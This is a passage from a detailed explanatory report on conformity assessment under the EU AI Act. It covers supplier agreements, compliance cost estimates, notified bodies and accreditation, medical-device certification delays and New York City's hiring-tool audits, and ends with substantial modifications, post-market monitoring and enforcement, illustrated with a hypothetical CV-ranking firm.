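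Serban and colleagues explain that developers of general-purpose models must write documentation for companies that build on them. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 25* also requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The CV firm might ask for notice before the model changes, a list of known weaknesses by language, and access to the old version while it tests the new one.

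The amended article expressly covers AI models. It exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools unless they supply general-purpose models. The duty therefore seems to apply even to a developer whose open model the CV firm downloaded, although a firm of 30 people would probably struggle to get that developer to sign an agreement. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would save the firm from drafting its own.

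A separate rule applies when a company turns somebody else's finished AI system into a high-risk one. If a recruitment agency adapts a general office chatbot to rank CVs, the agency becomes the provider. Since the July 2026 amendments, the chatbot's maker must give it three things:

1. technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
2. information about known limitations and failure modes
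3. targeted technical access, including for testing.

But the maker owes the agency none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. That exception doesn't apply to the written agreement between a high-risk provider and its supplier, so the CV firm has a stronger claim than the agency, although the supplier could still refuse to do business with the firm.

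An employer might paste a batch of CVs into ChatGPT. In ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments* (2025), the lawyer William Dunning says it is uncertain whether the high-risk rules would then apply and who would be responsible. If pasting in the CVs counts as changing the chatbot's intended purpose, the employer becomes the provider and needs a complete technical file, which few employers could write. The Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

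### Lighter rules for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized firms may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way, and the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. A firm that chooses this option must use a form that the Commission has to create, and notified bodies must accept it. The form may make the tests quicker to describe, but the firm still has to run them.

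The European Parliament and Council also let small and medium-sized firms simplify parts of their quality system if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Previously, only the smallest firms had this option. If a large recruitment group owned 30% of the CV firm, the firm would normally lose it. The Commission still has to specify in guidelines which parts a firm may simplify.

Every provider may scale its quality system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour needed for compliance. At the CV firm, one person could handle both complaints and incident reports. If the engineer who wrote the ranking code approved its test results, the firm would also save time, but it would lose a check it needs because no outsider reviews its work.

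### What compliance might cost

The main official estimate comes from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led for the Commission. It put the cost of compliance at 17% of the investment in a high-risk system. CEPS (2021) later explained that this figure applies only to a company that does not already meet any of the requirements. The study also assumed that 10% of AI systems would bear the cost, while the Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

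On these assumptions, a firm that invests €1 million in a high-risk system would pay at most €170,000 for compliance. The total would be at most 1.7% of all AI investment if high-risk systems cost as much on average as others.

Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, used the Commission's impact assessment to calculate a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Much of the dispute is about how many systems are high-risk. The Center said the Act would put more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors, by value, in that category. CEPS replied to such criticism that the main costs fall on particular systems that make up a small share of AI investment.

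The two sides also disagreed about the cost of quality management. According to Tech Monitor, the Center estimated that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that needs a quality management assessment. An EU official rejected this figure, saying the Center had confused the impact assessment with a supporting study. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the Center had included the cost of setting up a quality system. Commission staff had left it out, saying that most companies making AI systems already had one.

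That assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, which needs a quality system anyway, but doubtful for a software firm of 30 people. The official estimate is therefore probably too low for the CV firm. The €400,000 is an upper limit, and the Center calculated it before the EU introduced the newer concessions for small firms.

All these figures are forecasts based on the 2021 proposal, made before any company had to comply. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that the EU study calculated only compliance costs and didn't examine whether small firms would suffer more, or whether customers would pay higher prices or trust AI more.

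The newer official figure is no more helpful for a single firm, because it covers a whole package of digital reforms. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) announced that the package would save up to €5 billion by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

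### Whether the files become paperwork

Critics of technical files worry that companies will write them for an assessor and then forget about them. There is some evidence for this. Testing of the emotion-recognition software in the RIOT art installation, for example, exposed weaknesses that its documentation had missed. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for specific groups, which should expose some weaknesses of this kind, but a provider could still answer many of its other points vaguely.

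Filing or publishing documents doesn't guarantee their quality either. Outsiders can't see the assessments that Chinese companies file, and nobody reviews what British departments publish about their algorithms.

The RIOT study also supports the opposite view, because the researchers found the weaknesses while working through an assessment catalogue that required them to document reliability and fairness. And campaigners have made good use of the British records, even though no one has reviewed them.

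In a scandal that emerged in 2018, Dutch authorities used AI to detect benefit fraud without adequately testing it for bias, according to ICAEW. The system overwhelmingly targeted ethnic-minority families, and the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and carers. Pauline Norstrom, who runs an AI advisory firm, blames inadequate planning, risk assessment and governance. An Article 9 analysis would have required someone to write down whom the system might wrongly accuse and what to do about it, though it could not have guaranteed that anyone acted on it.

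The risk of empty paperwork is greatest for self-assessed products such as the CV tool, because an outsider may never read the file. A market surveillance authority could reduce that risk at modest cost by having an inspector pick a few rows from the firm's traceability table and ask to see the tests repeated on the version now on sale.

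## Who may assess, and how assessors are checked

A customer who relies on an outside assessor needs to know whether the assessor is competent. Few football clubs could judge a notified body's understanding of face identification, and few employers could judge an auditor of hiring software. In conformity assessment, a second organisation therefore checks the assessor, and other organisations check that one.

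### The chain behind a certificate

Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a non-profit public authority. It accredits laboratories, inspectors and certifiers, and monitors them afterwards. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under agreements run by European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) and its worldwide counterparts. A Finnish buyer can therefore rely on a report from an accredited Portuguese laboratory they know nothing about.

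These agreements recognise an assessor's competence but don't grant it legal powers. An accredited laboratory in Brazil can test the stadium system, but it can't issue a certificate under the AI Act unless the EU has an agreement with Brazil that allows this. A certificate from a notified body in any member state is valid in all of them, so a government that designates a weak assessor creates a problem for the others.

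Each kind of assessor has its own international standard.

| Assessor | Standard | What it might do for an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Test laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measure how often the stadium system confuses two faces |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examine the cameras and software in one stadium and judge whether they suit the purpose |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Review the technical file and test results, then certify the system |
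| Management-system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audit the provider's procedures |
| Validation or verification body | ISO/IEC 17029 | Check a claim, such as the CV firm's account of where its training data came from |

Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011. In a 2024 technical report on AI, CEN arranges the standards used in conformity assessment in five levels, from the rules for accreditation bodies at level 1 to the requirements for the product or organisation at level 5. Most of the missing AI standards belong at level 5, while the general rules for assessors have existed for years. An accreditation body can therefore confirm that a certifier is impartial and keeps proper records, but not that it uses the right limit for bias, because nobody has agreed on one.

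Neither the EU nor its member states have specified which standard applies to the bodies that carry out the AI Act's notified-body procedure. According to Jacobs and colleagues, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) makes a non-binding recommendation to use the standard for product certifiers, because the procedure includes a review of the technical file as well as an audit of the quality system.

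EA's recommendations are less consistent for AI inside other products. For some boats and radio equipment, EA recommends the standard for management-system certifiers and adds that auditors must know the product. In three other cases, it recommends the inspection standard with no additions. Assessors of similar AI components could therefore have passed different checks because the components are in different products.

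An assessor of AI products needs to understand both the product and how its maker works. CEN points out that nobody can test software exhaustively. Under the older medical device laws, notified bodies therefore expected software makers to submit their full quality system for assessment. The current law no longer requires this, but CEN knows of no maker of software devices that has chosen an assessment route without it.

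ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for management-system certifiers, including what auditors must know and how much time an audit should take. Without these rules, an experienced auditor from another industry might accept a well-written procedure for updating a model without asking how the company would detect a decline in the model's performance.

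ISO/IEC 42006 helps a buyer only if the certifier follows it, and certifiers can sell certificates without being accredited. An employer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should look up the certifier with the accreditation body and check that its accreditation covers AI management systems, since it may be accredited only for something else, such as environmental management.

### Becoming a notified body for AI

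A body that wants to assess AI under the Act applies to the notifying authority in its country. The authority checks the body's independence, staff, procedures and insurance. An accreditation certificate is the usual evidence of competence, but the body may submit other documents instead.

If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024) gives the original rule on what the notification must contain, including the assessment procedures, the types of AI system and the proof of competence. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the body is accredited, or two months if it relied on other documents to show its competence.

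Since July 2026, the authority has had to describe the body's scope with codes from the Act's new Annex XIV. The European Parliament and Council created three families of codes.

- Eleven product codes, one for each product law left in Section A of Annex I. They start at AIP 0102 because the missing first number would have belonged to machinery, which has moved to Section B.
- Three biometric codes, for remote identification, for sorting people into categories and for emotion recognition.
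- Eight technology codes. One is for expert systems and other AI based on rules or search. Five cover machine learning: structured data, sound and other signals, text, images and video, and systems that learn from their environment. Another covers generative AI, and the last covers emerging technologies, including AI agents.

The stadium system would need an assessor with the codes for remote identification (AIB 0201) and images (AIH 0204). The brain-bleed software would need the medical device code and the same image code. The codes stop a specialist in speech recognition from certifying face identification, but they are broad. A body that has only examined hospital scans could hold the image code, so the authority also has to look at the experience the body's staff have with faces. Recruitment systems have no code because they don't go to notified bodies. If the Commission ever required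 outside assessment of these systems, it would probably have to add one.

The amendments also simplify applications from bodies that already assess other products. A body can go through one application and one assessment for both the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law provides for this. A body that works under several product laws applies only once for AI, and its designation then covers all of them. It may also reuse documents from its earlier designations.

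### The interim power and its dates

Legislators have decided that a body notified under product law will need a separate AI designation, a point CEN's 2024 report had found unclear. A body notified under a Section A law may already assess the AI in those products without one if an authority has checked its independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence under that law. It must apply for AI designation by 28 January 2028.

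The condition about staff is the difficult one. BSI (2026), itself a notified body, argued before the final amendment that independence and integrity mean much the same under both laws, but that competence means something different. An authority that designated a body under device law checked whether its staff could assess medical devices, not whether they understood risks specific to AI. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from a German medical technology association, notes that almost all of the 51 bodies then designated under the medical device regulation were authorised for medical software. But staff who are good at checking software that calculates a drug dose may not know how to tell whether a training set represents the patients.

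The interim power may also end before any manufacturer needs the assessment. The preamble describes the power as lasting for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the high-risk rules for these products apply on 2 August 2028. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying and doesn't specify whether a body keeps the power while an authority considers its application. A manufacturer planning for August 2028 should ask its notified body when it plans to apply and what happens if the decision is late.

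The stadium system's provider can't use the interim arrangement, because no Section A law covers face identification. The provider needs a fully designated body, and the rules for its system apply eight months earlier, from 2 December 2027.

### How many assessors there are for AI

It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated for AI so far. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of these bodies and the activities each may perform, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 35*. A provider should check that list for the right codes before signing a contract.

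RAPS reports that Koen Cobbaert of Philips, chairing a conference panel, cited figures from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, showing that only 20 of its 44 members were interested in AI designation. Twenty might be enough if they include the largest bodies. But a manufacturer whose usual body stays out will have to move to another, which will need time to learn about its products. A speaker from BSI told the same panel that there was little guidance on the AI Act and that competent staff were hard to recruit.

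Governments have contributed to the shortage. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule in naming their authorities, including those that designate notified bodies. In October 2025 Team-NB warned that a lack of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Notified bodies highlight issue that could ‘massively hinder’ AI regulation*). The Commission plans guidelines on the skills assessors need and how to designate them, according to a document on IPEX, an exchange for EU parliamentary documents.

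The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with the problem more directly. Better Regulation's *Article 35 Notification* (2024) shows that member states must "strive" to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, to avoid bottlenecks. This duty is weak, but it does at least set a date. Both laws need assessors who understand software security, so notified bodies under each may compete for some of the same people.

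### The queue for medical devices

A law can demand more outside assessment than assessors can deliver, as happened with medical devices in the EU. The EU's current medical device regulation took effect in 2021 and required existing products to get new certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, partly because the notified bodies that assess devices couldn't keep up.

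The best figures come from a survey of all 53 notified bodies designated under EU device law, in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). By 28 February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications under the medical device regulation, and notified bodies had issued 18,010 certificates. The difference of almost 15,000 does not measure how many products are waiting, because about 9,700 applications concerned changes to existing certificates, manufacturers had withdrawn others, and one application can lead to several certificates.

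The number of certificates per 100 applications rose from about 25 in October 2022 to 55 by February 2026. Capacity took years to grow, with the number of designated bodies rising from 39 in March 2023 to 53 in early 2026.

A new certificate still takes a long time. The table shows what share of the notified bodies that had issued new certificates reported each length of time from signed contract to certificate.

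| Time to a new certificate | Quality system only | Quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

The stadium system needs an assessment of both. If AI assessments took the most common time, 13 to 18 months, the system's provider would have had to sign a contract between June and November 2026 to be ready when the rules apply. Software may be quicker to assess than a heart valve, but the first AI assessors will be learning the job.

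Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete, even before anyone reviewed the content. Bodies had refused 989 applications, about 3%, most often because the product lay outside the body's designation or the application was incomplete. A shortage of resources made up only about 6% of the reasons, but these figures exclude manufacturers turned away before they applied.

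Renewals add to assessors' work because device certificates expire after five years. According to Taylor (2026), *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance*, the Commission has proposed replacing this limit with periodic reviews based on a product's risk. That would free some assessors for new products, but the reviews would still need to be thorough enough to find older products that have become unsafe.

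### The PIP breast implants

An assessor may also be ineffective even when it is available and designated. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to about 300,000 women worldwide. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and audited the company regularly.

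PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence before they arrived. The auditors examined procedures and records, not the gel in finished implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Purchase records could have shown that PIP had bought too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold, but the ruling didn't require an auditor without such evidence to look at them. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices.

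An AI provider could deceive an assessor more easily than PIP did, because it could submit one version of a model and sell another without hiding any physical materials. The AI Act's rules on periodic audits don't mention unannounced visits. For software sold online, an assessor could open an ordinary customer account and rerun some of the original tests without telling the provider. This would cost much less than a surprise visit to a factory.

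### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and compares each group's rate with the highest rate. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

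Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If an auditor found the same ratio of 0.72 for the CV tool as the firm did in its own bias test, the law would let an employer publish the figure and keep using the tool. The city does not accredit auditors, and they need no particular qualification. They must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor.

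In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) reported that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer may have posted nothing because it doesn't use a tool the law covers, or because it has decided that its tool isn't covered, and it doesn't have to publish either fact. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the missing documents break the law.

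Employers have this discretion because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city's rules interpret the phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer using the CV tool could argue that the recruiter makes up her own mind and gives the interview more weight. The tool would then go unaudited, even though the applicant it ranked 41st would never get an interview.

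The city department responsible for the law did little to test such decisions. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know it is being used. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

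These results reflect the law's scope and enforcement more than the quality of the audits. The 18 published reports could all have been accurate. Europe is better placed in one respect, because the AI Act classifies a CV-ranking tool as high-risk however much weight the recruiter gives it. Providers can still misuse the exemption for minor tasks, but they have to register, so inspectors at least have a list to start from.

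### Whether an outsider does better

The case for an outside assessor rests mainly on independence, but the provider usually chooses and pays the assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in a randomised experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

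The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Pollution can also be metered and compared with a legal limit, unlike bias in hiring. But the experiment is strong evidence that the same profession can produce very different results depending on who appoints and checks its members. The AI Act uses part of this idea when the AI Office is responsible for an assessment. The notified body then acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays but lacks the usual freedom to choose the body.

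The provider normally knows the product better than an outside assessor does and has more access to it. The CV firm's engineers can examine every training record and run a thousand tests overnight, while an auditor sees only what the firm shows her unless she has a legal right to more. But an auditor who has examined ten hiring tools may recognise a fault that the engineers have never seen. The many incomplete device applications also suggest that manufacturers often overestimate how ready they are. Nobody has measured whether AI notified bodies find more faults than providers do, and nobody can until both kinds of assessment have a record.

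Outside assessment costs more, but the estimates for AI are old. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance checks would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements. At that price, even the CV firm could afford an outside check, but a body that has to hire scarce specialists may charge much more. The Act requires assessors to consider smaller firms' size when setting fees.

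Delay is probably the bigger objection to outside assessment for now. A firm that assesses itself can sell its product as soon as it finishes, whereas one that needs a notified body might wait more than a year, during which the model it started with might be updated several times. But delay is a weak reason to have no outside checks, since a laboratory could repeat a few important tests in much less time than a full assessment takes.

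If the CV firm hires an auditor voluntarily, the contract could deal with some of these problems. The auditor should choose the test CVs, have access to the version on sale, and be free to show customers the whole report, including any failures. The firm could also let a large customer choose the auditor from several qualified candidates. The firm would lose some control over the result, but the customer would have more reason to believe it.

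## Declaring conformity and dealing with later changes

Once the CV firm has tested its tool and checked the file, it has to declare that the tool conforms. This takes little paperwork. Dealing with later changes is harder, because the firm will keep changing the tool after the sale, and its assessment covers only the version it examined.

### Declaration, marking and registration

The EU declaration of conformity is a signed statement that a product meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity* lists the required contents, including the system's name and type, the provider's name and address, and a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". The declaration must also name any harmonised standards used and any notified body involved. The CV firm would list EN 18286 and no notified body.

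According to the European Commission's *Article 47*, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration of conformity, which it must keep up to date. A notified body that certified the stadium system would not take over that responsibility.

A provider whose product doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), a copy of the original Act. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. If the CV firm had a turnover of €4 million, it would pay at most €120,000. Victims may be able to claim compensation separately under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. An applicant who lost a job because of a biased ranking would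 have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

The provider also adds the CE marking, the letters found on toys and kettles sold in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 48* requires a product supplied digitally to carry a digital marking that users can easily reach, so the CV firm could put it on the login page. If a notified body assessed the tool, its identification number follows the letters, so a buyer who sees no number can tell that no notified body was involved.

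Before the sale, the provider of a stand-alone system must register itself and the system in an EU database, as activeMind.legal's *Article 49* sets out. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the database is public except for some security-related entries, and only public bodies have to register their use of a system. An applicant can therefore look up the CV tool but can't find out there which private employers use it, and employers must themselves tell applicants that they use it.

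Providers that claim the exemption for minor tasks must register too. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council removed two items from these providers' entries, the summary of why the system isn't high-risk and the list of countries where it is on sale. The public can still see which exemption a provider claims.

### Certificates and records

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a stand-alone product such as the stadium system, and up to five for AI in a product such as the brain-bleed software. The body can renew it after a reassessment. The CV tool has no certificate to expire, so the firm might never have to assess the tool again if it makes no substantial changes.

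The firm must keep the declaration and the technical file for ten years, but it need keep the tool's automatic logs for only six months. An applicant who complained after eight months might find that the firm still had every document on how it built the tool but no record of her ranking.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only its existing customers will use the new version. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, explains that a change made after sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

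The European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's preamble, covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, whereas the definition requires an actual effect. Almost any update could affect compliance, so the recital's wording would cover far more updates. Under either wording, the CV firm can't know what an update does until it has tested it, so it should rerun its main tests after each one.

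CERRE points out that when a modified product needs a new assessment, the Commission's general guide to product law lets manufacturers reuse tests and documents for anything the modification doesn't affect.

The stadium system's provider must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or just a supplement to its certificate. The CV firm, by contrast, decides alone whether a change to its own system requires a new assessment, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the change is minor.

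The Act also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. This wording best fits software that adapts by itself, whereas the CV firm retrains its tool and checks it before release. But the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes to any system, so the firm's planned changes are probably not substantial either.

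*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed providers' descriptions of planned changes must be. This gives providers a reason to write vague plans, since a line like "we may retrain the model on new data" could cover nearly anything. CERRE argues that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, which would rule out the vaguest plans.

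### The American change-control plan

The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission when the manufacturer needs to change it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. AI devices change more often than most hardware, so the FDA lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. Its current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

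- **A description of the modifications**, for example retraining brain-bleed software on images from new types of scanner.
- **A modification protocol**, which sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including the results it must achieve.
- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the plan exactly. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

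*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (how well it recognised patients with the disease) and specificity (how well it recognised patients without it). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

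Few manufacturers have such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. Of these plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers called the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and said the barriers were still unidentified. Some manufacturers may not expect to change their software much, or may not know at submission what they will want to change. The count also doesn't show how many of the 43 plans have been used.

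The American plan is more demanding than the EU's exception in one important way, because the FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can rely on it. In the EU, nobody outside the firm has to read the plan for a self-assessed product such as the CV tool. The Commission could still borrow the American three-part structure for its guidelines, which would make vague plans easier to spot.

### Four changes to the CV tool

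Suppose the firm assessed the tool for English-language CVs and set out in its file a plan to retrain it every three months on the same kind of data, with tests that each new version must pass.

| Change | Likely result | Main reason | Is the law clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on recent applications, within the plan | No new assessment | The firm planned the change and set limits | Mostly, though not on how detailed the plan must be |
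| Replacing the underlying language model | New assessment | The test results concern the old model | No |
| Ranking CVs in Polish | New assessment | The firm has no evidence of accuracy or fairness in Polish | No |
| Ranking employees for promotion | New assessment | The intended purpose changes | Yes, in most cases |

Retraining can gradually make a tool worse even when every update follows the plan. Suppose the plan allows each version to lower the ratio of women's to men's selection rates by up to 0.02 from the previous version. A ratio that started at 0.95 could fall to 0.79 after eight updates. The firm can prevent this by comparing every version with the one it originally assessed. Fibresolve's fixed targets prevent a gradual decline in overall performance, but its comparison of patient groups with the previous version could still allow a slow decline over several updates.

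CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared, and software companies would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification. But CERRE's concern is reasonable, since a provider that needed a new assessment for every correction might leave known faults in place.

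**Replacing the language model** is harder to classify because the new model may do better on every test. CERRE says the classification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the upgrade. A plan that requires any replacement to pass all the original tests is weak evidence that the firm assessed the change in advance, because the new model was unknown when the plan was written. Running those tests is also most of the work of a new assessment, so it is safer to do the new assessment.

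**A new language** doesn't change the tool's general purpose, which is still to rank job applicants. The closest case in CERRE's paper is a retailer that extends a tool from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies, and CERRE finds the law ambiguous there too. For Polish CVs, the effect on compliance matters more than whether the new language counts as a change of purpose. The model may misread Polish qualifications, and none of the firm's tests would detect the errors. The firm would not need a new assessment if it had planned and tested the Polish version in its first one.

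Ranking employees for promotion is a separate use in Annex III. CERRE says a shift from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. In its example, a retailer makes the change itself and gives the tool performance reviews and attendance records. The retailer then becomes the provider, perhaps without realising it, and must carry out the assessment.

In June 2026, the Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE. Until the Commission publishes them, the CV firm should record its reasons whenever it decides that a change doesn't need a new assessment.

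### Monitoring and serious incidents

After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its life, following the monitoring plan in its technical file. The CV firm depends on employers for much of this data, but they can't tell it how well rejected applicants would have done.

One of the firm's safeguards could help estimate how many good applicants the tool misses. If recruiters read ten random CVs from below the top 40 for each of 500 jobs, they will see 5,000 of the 180,000 CVs they would otherwise have ignored. If they thought 50 of those applicants, or 1%, deserved an interview, the tool would be missing about 1,800 good applicants a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,300 to 2,300.

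A harmless-looking update can also cause problems in another company's product. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they get worse on the ward. The second system uses the first one's scores to set its alarm threshold. If the first provider recalibrates its scores under an approved plan, the second system may start missing patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. The Act requires monitoring to cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but the hospital may be the only party that can see both systems.

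The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

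These deadlines are easier to apply to a death than to discrimination. A selection ratio of 0.72 from a small sample might be due to chance or might be the first sign of a serious breach. The firm should decide in its monitoring plan which result will trigger an investigation and how quickly it will collect more data.

### What authorities can demand

Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The authority can demand the technical file and full access to the training and test data. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough. Since July 2026, bodies that enforce equality law have had to request a provider's documents through this authority, although they can still use any other powers they have to ask the provider directly.

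If the authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally in no more than 15 working days. A withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also covers copies in use. The CV firm could recall its system by switching off the web service, but a company whose customers had downloaded the software would need their help. If the provider doesn't act, the authority can ban the product in its own country. The other member states must then restrict it too, unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months.

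An authority can also order action against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the firm has declared conformity.

The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect offices, copy records and order a company to explain its system. Companies that refuse to cooperate face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

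Member states must appoint authorities before these powers can be used. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 member states discussed their work on appointing market surveillance authorities, more than 15 months after the deadline for naming them.

### The incentive to sell early

The CV firm could avoid the high-risk rules by launching its tool a little earlier than planned. One lawful sale to a private employer before 2 December 2027 would bring the tool under the exemption for existing products, which lasts until the design changes significantly.

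The original Act exempted only systems on the market before 2 August 2026, when the rules were first due to apply. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* points out that this cut-off would not have protected a product launched during the postponement. The amended Act ties the cut-off to the new start date instead.

CERRE notes that a product can count as placed on the market even when a company supplies it free of charge in the course of business. Giving the first copy of the tool to one employer for free in November 2027 might therefore secure the exemption for every later private customer. A trial under the Act's rules for real-world testing would not count as placing the tool on the market.

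Selling early has disadvantages too. Discrimination and data-protection law would still apply, and a careful employer might refuse to buy a tool without a declaration of conformity. The firm would also have less freedom to improve the tool. The original Act's preamble treats a "significant change" in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Because an exempt tool has no initial assessment in which the firm could have planned later changes, even routine retraining could be harder to defend.

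The firm also relies on an outside developer's language model. If the developer withdraws the model in 2029, the firm will have to replace it and will probably lose the exemption. A lender's credit-scoring formula that depends on no outside supplier could stay exempt for much longer. Legislators could have limited this advantage by setting a final compliance date for systems intended for private customers, as they did for those intended for public authorities.

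## Assessing general-purpose models without standards

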